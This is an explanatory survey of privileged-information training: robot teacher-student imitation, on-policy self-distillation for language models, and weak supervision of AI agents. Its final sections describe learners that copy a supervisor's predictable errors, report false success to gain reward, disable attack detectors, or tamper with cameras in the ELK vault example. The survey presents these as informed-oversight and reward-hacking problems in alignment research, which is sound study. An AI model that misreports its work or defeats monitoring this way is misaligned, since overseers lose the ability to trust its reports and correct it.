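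One way to make a teacher safer to copy is to train it with extra motor noise. A teacher with perfect control might walk along the very edge of a platform, where a difference of a few centimetres changes which way it should step. A teacher whose movements are unreliable has reason to keep to the middle, where the same step is right over a wide range of positions. A student that can't see exactly where it is can copy this noise-trained teacher much more safely.

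In the experiment, students trained in an environment with a noise level of 0.2, and their teachers had trained at levels from 0.1 to 0.5. The teacher trained at 0.2 was the best prepared for that environment, but some teachers trained with more noise produced better students, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. The advantage disappeared when the student's environment had no noise, presumably because the student could then identify the state nearly perfectly.

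Song and colleagues didn't study tasks in which the student has to gather information. Making the teacher clumsier would do nothing for the student in the two-door game, because even a clumsy teacher knows where the prize is. Other remedies can get the student to look:

| Remedy | Why the student would learn to look |
|---|---|
| Follow the reward where the student can't predict the teacher's advice | Looking first earns 9 and guessing earns 0 |
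| Reward the teacher for being easy to copy | The teacher looks too, because the student can't copy an immediate choice of door |
| Hide the privileged information from the teacher | The teacher needs to look for itself |
| Tell the student what exploring costs | The student works out that looking is worth the price |

### Switching between advice and reward

Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, decides at every step how far to trust the teacher. It trains an extra, auxiliary policy purely to imitate the teacher from the student's inputs. If the auxiliary policy can't match the teacher in some situation, the student probably lacks the information to do so. The weight on imitation is

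$$w = e^{-\alpha D},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the auxiliary policy's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly trust declines. The student's loss is $w$ times the imitation loss plus $1 - w$ times the reinforcement learning loss.

In the two-door game, before the student looks, the auxiliary policy gives each door a probability of ½, while the teacher is certain which door is right. This makes $D = \log 2$ and $w = 2^{-\alpha}$, or 1/256 if $\alpha$ is 8, so the student learns whether to look almost entirely from reward. After the student looks, the auxiliary policy can predict the teacher perfectly, so $w$ is 1 and the student learns which door to open by copying the teacher.

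Poisoned Doors is a harder game, designed to defeat simpler combinations of imitation and reward. One of four doors earns 1 but needs a ten-digit code, with three options per digit, that is the same in every episode. Of the other three doors, one earns 2 and two lose 2, and their positions change each time. The teacher knows where the 2 is and opens that door. A student that copies the teacher picks one of the three at random and loses ⅔ on average. With reinforcement learning alone, the student would have to find the right code by chance among 59,049 possibilities. Starting with imitation and switching to reward later makes matters worse, because the student first learns to avoid the door with the code, which is the only one worth choosing if it doesn't know where the 2 is.

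The table compares the methods on this game and on three navigation tasks. In the lava maze, the teacher gave random advice near the goal.

| Training | Poisoned Doors (reward) | Lava maze (reward) | Reaching a given point | Finding an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0.02 | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Both, without adaptive weights | −0.17 | 0.74 | 78.2% | 19.8% |
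| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.94 | 88.2% | 29.9% |

ADVISOR was the only method to solve Poisoned Doors, presumably because the teacher always gives the same advice about the code, so the student can safely copy it. In the search for objects, reinforcement learning alone finished slightly ahead of ADVISOR, but ADVISOR learned faster. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR had a success rate of 22.7%, compared with 11.1% for reinforcement learning alone.

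ADVISOR weights the teacher's advice by how predictable it is, so it could ignore the random advice in the lava maze, but predictable advice can also be bad for the student. In Heaven-Hell, the student needs to visit the priest before choosing an exit, but an informed teacher would recommend walking to the fork regardless of which exit is good. The auxiliary policy would predict this advice perfectly, so ADVISOR would give it full weight and train the student to walk past the only source of information.

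Combining imitation and reward in a fixed mixture can help when developers have only a crude reward. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, trained simulated cars to imitate recorded human drivers while restricting what the cars could see. They added a small penalty for each moment when the car hit something or left the road. The penalty reduced the share of scenarios in which the car left the road from 7.2% to 4.3% for a car that saw only 4 metres around itself. But it also reduced this share from 7.8% to 6.7% for a car that received everything the sensors had recorded, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to the imitation gap.

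### Changing the teacher

If developers train the teacher, they can train it to behave in ways the student can copy. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2025) train the teacher and student together, and subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward whenever the student's action probabilities differ from the teacher's. The penalty steers the teacher away from situations where the student can't copy it. A second training term pushes the teacher's actions directly towards the student's. The student acts from camera images, which are slow to render, so a third network estimates the student's actions from the teacher's inputs.

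In the two-door game with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a teacher that opens the correct door at once earns $10 - \lambda \log 2$, since the student can only guess. A teacher that looks first earns 9, with no penalty once the student has learned to follow. Looking first is better for the teacher if $\lambda$ is greater than about 1.44. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the teacher keeps opening the correct door at once, which the student can't copy.

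The researchers first tried the method on a maze with a safe path through lava. Only the teacher could tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher took the path, and its students failed. The adapted teacher went around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test.

A harder task was flying a drone between pillars. The teacher knew the distance to every pillar, while the student had a forward-facing camera. All the teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, but a student trained with DAgger succeeded in 8% of flights because the pillars were often out of view. The adapted teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, and its student succeeded in 46% of flights. Two methods that trained the student with reward as well as imitation of a fixed teacher reached 30% and 31%.

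Most of the improvement over DAgger came from having the teacher and student share the layer that turns internal features into actions. With this design but no adaptation of the teacher, the student succeeded in 38% of flights. With adaptation, the success rate was eight percentage points higher, but each version was trained only three times, and the results without adaptation varied by about 11 points. The evidence for adaptation is stronger in a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer. The student succeeded about 60% of the time without adaptation and between 77% and 95% with it, depending on the size of the penalty. Adapted teachers had learned to keep the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle.

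An earlier method by Andrew Warrington and colleagues also adapts the teacher. As Messikommer and colleagues describe it, the teacher's training includes the student's attempts, so that the teacher's behaviour stays within what the student can do.

### Limiting what the teacher sees

A simpler approach is to withhold the information from the teacher. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, trained a 90 cm tall humanoid robot to walk, climb and vault over obstacles. Apart from one signal about foot contact, they gave the walking teacher's actor only quantities that the student could infer. They gave the rest of the privileged information to the critic, which the student never has to copy.

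A restricted teacher can still be useful because its inputs are cleaner. This one received an exact scan of the ground's height, while the student had a noisy depth camera with a narrow view. In the two-door game, however, a restricted teacher would have to learn that looking helps, so training it would be no easier than training the student directly.

The researchers didn't test a teacher with unrestricted inputs, so their results don't show how much the restriction helped. They do show how much of a gap remained, and what reduced it:

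| Policy | Climbing 60 cm | Climbing 75 cm | Stepping stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Student | 99.2% | 33.4% | 99.9% |
| Student without the final stage of reinforcement learning | 88.4% | 17.0% | 34.6% |
| Student without memory | 54.0% | 0% | 0% |

The student has trouble with the highest obstacle because its camera moves during the approach, making the height hard to judge. A final stage of training on reward helped on every task in the table, but in Poisoned Doors it came too late. The robot already behaved roughly correctly and only had to adjust to its own camera, whereas the student in Poisoned Doors had learned to avoid the right door altogether.

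### Exploring without a reward

All of these remedies need a reward signal somewhere in training. Sometimes developers have only recordings of an expert, which contain no examples of exploring to gain information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) starts by inferring which rewards would explain the expert's behaviour. The developer then adds a prior, which is an advance estimate of how much reward the agent loses by exploring. The method uses both to compute the policy with the highest average reward, given the agent's uncertainty about the hidden state. That policy explores whenever it expects the information to gain more reward than exploring loses.

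A test of the method used a version of the tiger problem, with rewards of 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening. If listening is fully reliable and later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, copying the expert earns about −45, while listening first earns about 9. The recordings show that the expert seeks the treasure and avoids the tiger, but they don't show the penalty for listening.

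The results depended on the developer's estimate of that cost. When the estimate made listening too unattractive, the agent listened too little and found the treasure less often. When it made listening as attractive as the treasure, the agent listened forever. Estimates between these extremes worked well here and in a larger maze that the agent saw as an image. Vuorio and colleagues also had to specify in advance which states were safe to explore, and they gave the agent the exact probabilities of the hidden states instead of having it learn them.

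## What happens when a language model is taught by a copy of itself that sees the answer?

Robots usually get a privileged teacher from a simulator. Developers can make one for a language model more easily, by putting the answer to a problem into the prompt of a second copy of the model. Four research groups published versions of this method in January and February 2026. It is called on-policy self-distillation because the student trains on its own attempts, as in DAgger, and the teacher is the same model.

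Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used it for mathematics. Training on one problem has four steps:

1. The student reads the problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem, a worked solution, an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, and the student's attempt.
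3. The teacher writes nothing. At every position in the attempt, it computes a probability for each possible next token, given what the student had written up to that point.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.

Let $x$ be the problem, $z$ the worked solution, $\hat y$ the student's attempt, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_0$ the frozen copy. The loss is

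$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, z, \hat y_{<n}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\Big)\right],$$

where $\hat y_{<n}$ is the part of the attempt before position $n$. Zhao and colleagues also capped how much any one token could add to the loss. Without the cap, differences in style, such as the words that connect reasoning steps, outweighed differences in the mathematics.

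The usual alternative, GRPO, compares the final rewards of several attempts at a problem, so it provides no training signal if they all succeed or all fail. With the smallest model that Zhao and colleagues trained, this happened in more than half of GRPO's batches within 100 updates. Self-distillation provides a target for every token, even in a failed attempt. It also needs only one short attempt per problem, whereas their GRPO runs used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. However, *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that one self-distillation update on an 8-billion-parameter model takes 20.6 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for GRPO at an equal budget.

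### The first results

The other three groups gave the teacher different information. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) gave it error messages from failed programs, or one of the model's own successful attempts at the same problem. In one of their examples, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is that the function shouldn't include $n$. With this feedback in its prompt, the same model lowers the probabilities of the few tokens that caused the mistake and leaves most of the other probabilities unchanged.

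In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's response to each question. Penaloza and colleagues gave theirs a stronger model's successful actions, and also trained the student on the task's ordinary reward.

| Study | What the teacher sees | Task | Alternative method | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A worked solution | Three mathematics competitions | 64.0% (GRPO) | 64.8% |
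| Hübotter and colleagues | Error messages or a successful attempt | Competitive programming | 41.2% (GRPO) | 48.8% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | An expert's response | Medical reasoning | 23.5% (imitating the responses) | 43.7% |
| Penaloza and colleagues | A stronger model's actions | Planning trips with tools | 27.5% (reward only) | 37.5% |

All of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The medical model scored 31.2% before training, so imitating the experts' short answers made it worse. Its responses also became much shorter, which suggests it learned to reason less. With self-distillation, its responses kept most of their length.

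The mathematics result is weaker than it looks because it compares each method's best checkpoint, or saved version of the model. After 100 updates, the self-distilled model averaged 63.4%, below GRPO's best score. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved more, from 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 updates.

### Taking the solution away

The teacher in these mathematics experiments had a second advantage. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models, which can write out long reasoning before answering (thinking mode) or skip it (direct mode). The student wrote its attempts in direct mode, while the teacher scored them in thinking mode. To measure what the solution contributes, researchers must remove it and keep the modes fixed.

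In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) did this with 5,319 mathematics problems. They wrote or extracted six views of each solution, all ending in the same answer, and trained a separate student with each view. They also trained students with no solution or with the answer to a different problem. The table shows how much the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved after 100 updates, from a starting accuracy of about 80% in thinking mode.

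| What the teacher sees | Average length (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| Answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| Full reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

Even when the teacher sees no solution, the model still makes more than half of the largest gain, and showing the teacher more text doesn't consistently increase the gain. The polished solution added 1.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 2.41), but six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

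The content of the solution still matters somewhat. Replacing the polished solution with one of the same length for another problem lowered accuracy by about two points, as did replacing the key steps in the same way. Both differences remained significant after correction, but each comes from a single training run. In a second model, SmolLM3, the full reasoning added 2.0 points after 50 updates, but after 100 updates every student was worse than the original model.

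Most of the improvement may come from making existing abilities easier to use. The Qwen students improved most on problems that the original model had never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode.

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two advantages by also switching off the teacher's thinking mode. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 19.3% in direct mode on the three competitions that Zhao and colleagues used.

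| What the teacher sees | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher in direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Only thinking teachers produced large gains, and the best of them saw no solution. The students had learned to think in direct mode. Their responses became several times longer, and they often wrote the marker that closes a block of thinking, although direct mode had already closed that block. Ordinary imitation of the solutions did even better in this test, reaching 50.0%. When the researchers tested the students in thinking mode, as Zhao and colleagues had, those with a thinking teacher scored about 65% whichever solution the teacher saw, up from 63.1%.

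### Following the solution through training

The solution may add so little to the student's score because it doesn't help the teacher, or because it helps the teacher but the benefit doesn't pass to the student. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) examined four stages at which the benefit could be lost, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

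**Can the teacher use the solution?** The teacher was tested only on problems that the model had failed in all twelve attempts. At 4 billion parameters, its success rate was 1.14% with the problem alone, 1.70% with another problem's solution and 64.20% with the right one. Some of this was copying, as a third of the confirmed improvements across the three model sizes closely reproduced the supplied solution. The solution also helped the teacher continue from a student's faulty attempt, raising its success rate by 22.5 to 26 percentage points.

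But the teacher could rarely tell that an attempt was faulty. Qiu and Agarwal showed it the opening of an attempt and asked whether the reasoning was correct so far. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the openings that contained an error, and the two larger models flagged fewer than they did without the solution. Formatting was part of the problem, since 3% to 21% of the teacher's replies were unreadable and counted as wrong. Still, a model can evidently follow the supplied solution to a correct answer without noticing where the student went wrong.

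**Are the teacher's probabilities a guide to good reasoning?** Training uses the teacher's probabilities, not its verdicts. Adding the solution changed these probabilities at every model size, but in most tests they differed from the student's by about as much on correct attempts as on incorrect ones. Qiu and Agarwal also stopped attempts just before an error and had the student write four short continuations. They picked one continuation by the student's probabilities and one by how much the teacher's probability exceeded the student's. The second method led to more correct answers only at 1.7 billion parameters, where the success rate rose from 57.4% to 63.1%. At larger sizes, the difference was about one percentage point or less and could be chance.

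When a thinking teacher trained a student in direct mode, the student ended up better if the teacher had seen only the problem than if it had also seen the solution. After 20 updates, students whose teachers saw the solution were slightly ahead. By 100 updates, students whose teachers saw only the problem led by 15.2 percentage points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 at 8 billion. Their 1.4-point lead at 1.7 billion could be chance.

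A stricter comparison puts both teacher and student in thinking mode. Without the solution, the two start out identical and training has no effect, so any change must come from the solution. In this setting, standard self-distillation made all three models worse, by 1.9 to 3.6 points. A modified method, Purified OPSD, improved them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. It discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from having the solution, and keeps the targets close to what the original model would predict from the problem alone. The student can therefore learn something from the solution, but the standard loss also transfers behaviour that makes it worse.

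Qiu and Agarwal had another model locate the errors in failed attempts, and trained students on verified corrections. The students became better at predicting the corrections, but when they had to continue from a faulty attempt themselves, they did worse than students with standard training. The pilot was small, with 20 to 25 test questions, most of which the models could already solve.

### New problems and old ones

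The programming result in the first table has a different weakness. Adhinarta and colleagues point out that Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on every problem in the benchmark with half of each problem's test cases hidden, then evaluated it on the same problems. A program that passes the visible test cases will usually pass the hidden ones too, so the result doesn't show whether the model can solve new problems.

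Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the training on half of the problems and tested the model on the other half. The table shows the change in accuracy on the unseen problems after 200 updates.

| Model | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | +2.6 | −9.9 |

The self-distilled 8-billion-parameter model improved by 18.4 points on hidden test cases for the problems it had trained on, so the original advantage was real but limited to those problems. For the Qwen models, the advantage was also temporary, since GRPO overtook self-distillation after about 160 updates.

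Hübotter and colleagues did use separate test questions for science and tool use, on which self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. In the repeated experiment, the methods scored about the same on the subject they had trained on, at 66.1% and 67.0%. But self-distillation on one science lowered accuracy in the other subjects by 7 to 17 percentage points on average, while GRPO raised it slightly.

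### Why a teacher with the answer gives poor advice

One explanation is that the teacher assigns higher probability to the solution it was given than to other correct ones. Qiu and Agarwal cite a study by Sarthak Harne and colleagues that found this bias. If the given solution uses algebra, a student that starts with a valid counting argument may get low scores for correct steps.

The bias can also reduce variety when the supplied solution is one of the model's own correct attempts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the method then rewards an attempt $y$ for its statistical association with the attempt $z$ in the teacher's prompt,

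$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, z)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

which is positive when seeing $z$ makes $y$ more probable. Ideal reinforcement learning would leave the relative probabilities of two correct attempts unchanged. Self-distillation can increase the probability of whichever was already more common.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 80% of the time and by counting 20% of the time, and both methods are correct. The teacher sees one of these attempts at random and gives 95% probability to the method used in it. If training minimizes the divergence from student to teacher, as Hübotter and colleagues do in their starting formulation, the best student averaged over these attempts uses algebra 85% of the time. A second round raises this to 89%. Adhinarta and colleagues observed the same narrowing in programming, where self-distilled models produced fewer distinct solutions than models trained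 with GRPO.

Another explanation is that training may discourage the student from checking its work, because a teacher that has the solution has little reason to write "wait" or try another approach. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that accuracy in five thinking models fell by as much as 17% in relative terms, and that the drop was larger when the teacher had more privileged information.

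Zhang and colleagues confirmed that teachers with solutions assign lower probabilities to words such as "wait", "but" and "check". They then removed those words from the training loss. The students used them about as often as before, and their accuracy didn't improve. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which self-distillation hurts students by penalizing a few words. But the students in this test trained in direct mode, where self-distillation was helping, so the result doesn't show what would happen to students that train on long reasoning, where self-distillation hurts performance.

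The solution may also contain information that the student can't recover. Qiu and Agarwal cite work by Zhu and colleagues on students that learn an average over teachers with different privileged information. That average can lack information the student needs when it works without the teacher. This is another example of the imitation gap.

A worked solution is an unusual kind of privileged information because it follows from the problem and so contains no hidden facts. A student with unlimited ability could derive it, but a real student may be unable to, and then the solution is as inaccessible to that student as a hidden fact would be.

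Adhinarta and colleagues tested the quality of the advice without relying on any of these explanations. If $J$ is the expected reward on new problems and $g$ is the direction of an update, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the reward by about $\eta\, \nabla J \cdot g$. They estimated $\nabla J$ and $g$ at the start of training. In mathematics, the updates from all 24 versions of self-distillation on Qwen3 models pointed away from higher reward. These updates were nearly identical from run to run, so noise wasn't the problem. But the test measures only the first step, and some of the same versions later produced large gains in direct mode by teaching the student to think.

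### Which privileged information helps

Tool-use tasks provide better evidence that privileged information helps. In the experiments by Penaloza and colleagues, the teacher and student differ only in whether the prompt describes a stronger model's actions, so a difference in thinking mode can't explain the gains.

They found that the most detailed information usually worked best for self-distillation. On trip planning, both Qwen3 models got their best results from the full list of tool calls with their arguments. On customer service tasks for a shop, this list worked best for the 4-billion-parameter model but worst for the 8-billion-parameter one. Seeing the list had shifted the larger model's probabilities very far from the student's.

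Penaloza and colleagues got higher scores with a related method, π-Distill, in which the teacher writes the attempts and can also learn from reward. It reached 44.1% on trip planning, compared with 37.5% for self-distillation. Training the teacher matters because a model may need training to use a hint well. Some hints at first made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at trip planning, but became useful after the teacher was trained with them.

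The method also works less well when the model is worse at learning from its prompt. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary imitation at 3 billion parameters, but four points better at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion.

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) reports a similar dependence on model size when the model's own work replaces supplied solutions. The teacher receives the student's shortest correct attempt at a problem and scores the longest incorrect one, and the student also trains with GRPO. At 8 billion parameters, the student averaged 65.6% on three mathematics competitions, 0.8 points more than with self-distillation from supplied solutions. Smaller models did better with the supplied solutions, perhaps because their own correct attempts were less reliable.

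### Written rules that developers later remove

Developers can use the same method to teach a model rules. They put a written policy in the model's prompt, collect its responses, and train the model to give those responses when the policy is no longer in the prompt. Researchers call this context distillation, and Shenfeld and colleagues cite examples from 2022 that used behavioural guidelines.

A written policy should be easier for the student to learn than worked solutions, because the policy is the same for every prompt. The student learns the teacher's probabilities averaged over whatever the student can't see. If the hidden text never changes, that average is the teacher's own behaviour, and the student can store the policy in its parameters. Lopez-Paz and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where students benefited when the same three features mattered in every example,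 but not when the relevant features varied between examples.

This argument applies only to prompts like those in training. A student might reproduce the right responses without learning the rule behind them, then break the rule in an unfamiliar situation. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a related test with facts instead of rules, using articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's original training. Some test questions were directly about the articles, while others, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, required using the facts indirectly.

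| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating written answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The self-distilled model did almost as well as one that could still read the article, even on questions unlike those in its training. This is encouraging for written policies, but the evidence is indirect because a rule, unlike a fact about an earthquake, often conflicts with what a user wants.

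The removed text can also leave traces in the student's responses. Some of Shenfeld and colleagues' student models began with phrases like "Based on the text...", although their prompts contained no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each response during training largely fixed this. The researchers had more trouble teaching behaviour that was far from what the model already did, such as getting a model that answers directly to write out its reasoning first. A policy that requires such a large change may need a different kind of training.

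## What changes when the supervisor knows less than the learner?

A language model with the answer in its prompt has more information than the student it teaches. When a person rates an AI agent's work, the agent often has more information than the person. The same rule about prediction means that a less-informed student must average over what it can't see and that a better-informed learner can copy its supervisor's mistakes.

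### Averaging and copying

Let $L$ be the label a teacher or supervisor gives, such as "approve", and let $I$ be everything the learner can see. If training minimizes cross-entropy or squared error, the learner's best prediction is the probability of the label given what it sees, $P(L \mid I)$.

For a student that can't see what its teacher sees, this is the teacher's answer averaged over the possible hidden states. The same average made students wander down the lighthouse corridor.

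Now suppose that the learner sees $x$ and the supervisor sees only a part of it, $v(x)$. For a software agent, $x$ might be every file it read and every command it ran, and $v(x)$ the report it wrote at the end. The label depends only on the report and perhaps on some chance in how the supervisor judges it, so

$$P(L \mid x) = P(L \mid v(x)).$$

The learner knows what the supervisor saw, so it has nothing left to average over and can predict her judgement, with certainty if she always judges the same evidence the same way. The formula doesn't include whether the work was really good. A learner that reports the truth instead disagrees with her labels exactly as often as she is wrong, so its error rate in training equals hers.

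Often each party knows something the other doesn't. In Tong's model, for instance, only the human knows what she wants. The learner's best prediction then averages over the things she might want and includes any of her mistakes that the learner can foresee.

All of this is elementary probability. It shows which predictions give the lowest training loss, but not which ones a real network will learn.

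### A thousand tasks

Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 pieces of work, of which 800 are good and 200 are flawed, but 150 of the flawed ones look fine to her. She approves 950 pieces and judges 850 of the 1,000 correctly. The learner can detect every flaw and predict which ones she will miss.

| Kind of work | Number | Supervisor's label | Learner that copies her | Learner that reports the truth |
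|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Visibly flawed | 50 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Flawed but looks fine | 150 | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| **Matches her labels** | | | 100% | 85% |
| **Matches the truth** | | 85% | 85% | 100% |

Training on her labels favours the copying learner by 15 percentage points. More labels of the same kind would not change this, because she would miss the same flaws again.

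The result is different if she makes just as many mistakes at random. Suppose each label has a 15% chance of being wrong, whatever the work is like. For any given task, the correct label is then the more likely one, and nothing the learner sees can tell it when she will slip. Reporting the truth matches 85% of her labels on average, and no other rule does better on new tasks. (A large network could memorize the wrong labels in its training set, but that wouldn't help it predict new ones.)

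Repetition also reduces random errors. If three reviewers with independent 15% error rates vote on each task, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, and with five reviewers this falls to under 3%. If all five make errors on the same tasks, the majority is still wrong 15% of the time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also separates random from systematic errors in its model of human judgement. A training scheme can overcome random errors by asking people often enough, but it must also be robust to systematic ones, which is a separate requirement.

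This explains why evidence that networks tolerate bad labels offers only limited reassurance. Networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one. Spread over ten digits, the random labels give each digit two on average, so the correct digit is still the most common label, with three. If labellers always misread the same smudged 7s as 1s, the most common label for those images would be wrong.

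Whether an error is random also depends on what the learner sees, so giving a learner more information can turn random errors into systematic ones. For example, a rater might approve everything after five o'clock. If fewer than half of the flawed tasks reach her after five, a learner that can't see the time does best by reporting the truth, but one that can see it does best by approving everything after five.

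Training can also change which errors remain. If the learner in the example fixes the 50 flaws that the supervisor caught, the supervisor will approve all 1,000 pieces of work and still be right about 850. She will then miss every remaining flaw, up from three quarters of the flaws before the fixes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI agents for alignment research, argues that optimization will likewise concentrate agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also argues that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones, because the agents share weights, data and training processes. Extra AI reviewers would then remove fewer errors than the same number of independent people.

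### Faster learning and the wrong goal

Robot training usually has a correct reward. In a simulator, the developer can compute from the true state whether a robot fell over or a drone hit a pillar. Developers can still write a bad reward, for example by forgetting to penalize something, but they have the facts to write a good one. A privileged critic helps the robot progress faster towards a goal that doesn't depend on the critic's estimates. A privileged teacher can mislead its student, but developers can detect this by measuring the student's reward.

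With a weak supervisor, the error is in the goal itself. In the two-door game, the reward depended on where the prize really was, so the learner did best by looking first, which took 1 point off the 10 for finding the prize and left 9. Suppose the reward instead comes from a rater who can't see behind the doors. She gives 10 points when the learner reports finding the prize and takes away 10 when it reports failure. Looking first and reporting honestly still earns 9, but opening either door without looking and always reporting success earns 10, even though the learner finds the prize only half the time and would average 0 under the original reward.

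A critic that knows where the prize is would not fix this, because it is trained to predict the rater's scores. The more accurate its predictions are, the sooner the learner discovers that looking lowers its reward by 1 and gains it nothing. The learner's measured reward would also rise throughout training, so the developer's usual sign of progress would be misleading.

Language-model developers often train a reward model to imitate human ratings, then use its scores as the reward for training another model. The reward model is in the learner's position in the table, and any mistakes it copies from the ratings become part of the other model's goal. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* warns that a reward model trained on flawed judgements can learn to systematically approve outputs that are subtly incorrect, manipulative or harmful. Separate theory covers how an agent behaves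 when its reward comes from someone with a partial view.

### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this difficulty in 2016 as the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent A that produces an action $y$ and receives a reward $B(y)$ from an overseer B, who wants the action to have a high true value $U(y)$. If $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to A, then from A's point of view, maximizing the reward is the same as maximizing the true value.

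"Efficient" here means roughly that A can't predict which way the overseer's estimate is wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(y) - B(y) \mid \text{what A knows}\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The expected reward of every action then equals its expected value, so the action with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value. In the example with 1,000 tasks, A can predict that the overseer will overrate 150 of them, so the condition fails. But the condition is stricter than necessary. If the overseer makes random errors 15% of the time, it approves good work 85% of the time and flawed work 15% of the time, so an agent seeking approval still has reason to do good work.

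Arbital's page also claims that the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. In Christiano's original example, an agent asked for a new picture might copy an obscure one. The agent knows where its picture came from, but an overseer who has only the picture might have to search through everything ever painted to find the source. In this example, knowing how the agent produced the picture matters more than being generally capable.

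In a later example of Christiano's with higher stakes, an agent defends a computer system and receives a high reward when the system doesn't appear to have been attacked. It can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have detected them.

An overseer could give a low rating to any action she doesn't understand. Christiano replies that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent that can never use them will be less capable than one that can, and other developers may build the more capable one. If the overseer accepts such actions because similar ones worked before, she is again relying on what looked like success. Christiano's objection is that the strict rule limits what an agent can do, not that the rule is flawed. How much it limits the agent depends on how much of the agent's usefulness comes from actions that nobody can explain, which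 surely varies between tasks.

The overseer could also ask the agent to explain its actions, but Christiano sees two obstacles. The overseer most needs to know why an action is bad, and an agent seeking approval has no reason to tell her. Some of what the agent knows may also consist of patterns in its training data that are too complicated to explain in a way she could follow.

Tests of oversight methods can miss the problem if the human evaluators know things that the model doesn't. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the evaluators' extra knowledge had probably contributed to the good results, and they expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

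### Eliciting latent knowledge

By 2021 Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) reframed the problem as a question about a single trained model. If a model has inferred that something is wrong, how can developers train it to report it?

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many devices and works as follows:

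1. A predictor takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People judge whether the predicted video looks good.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of.

Many possible plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. But the predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly without representing the swap or the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Information that a model uses internally but doesn't output is called latent knowledge.

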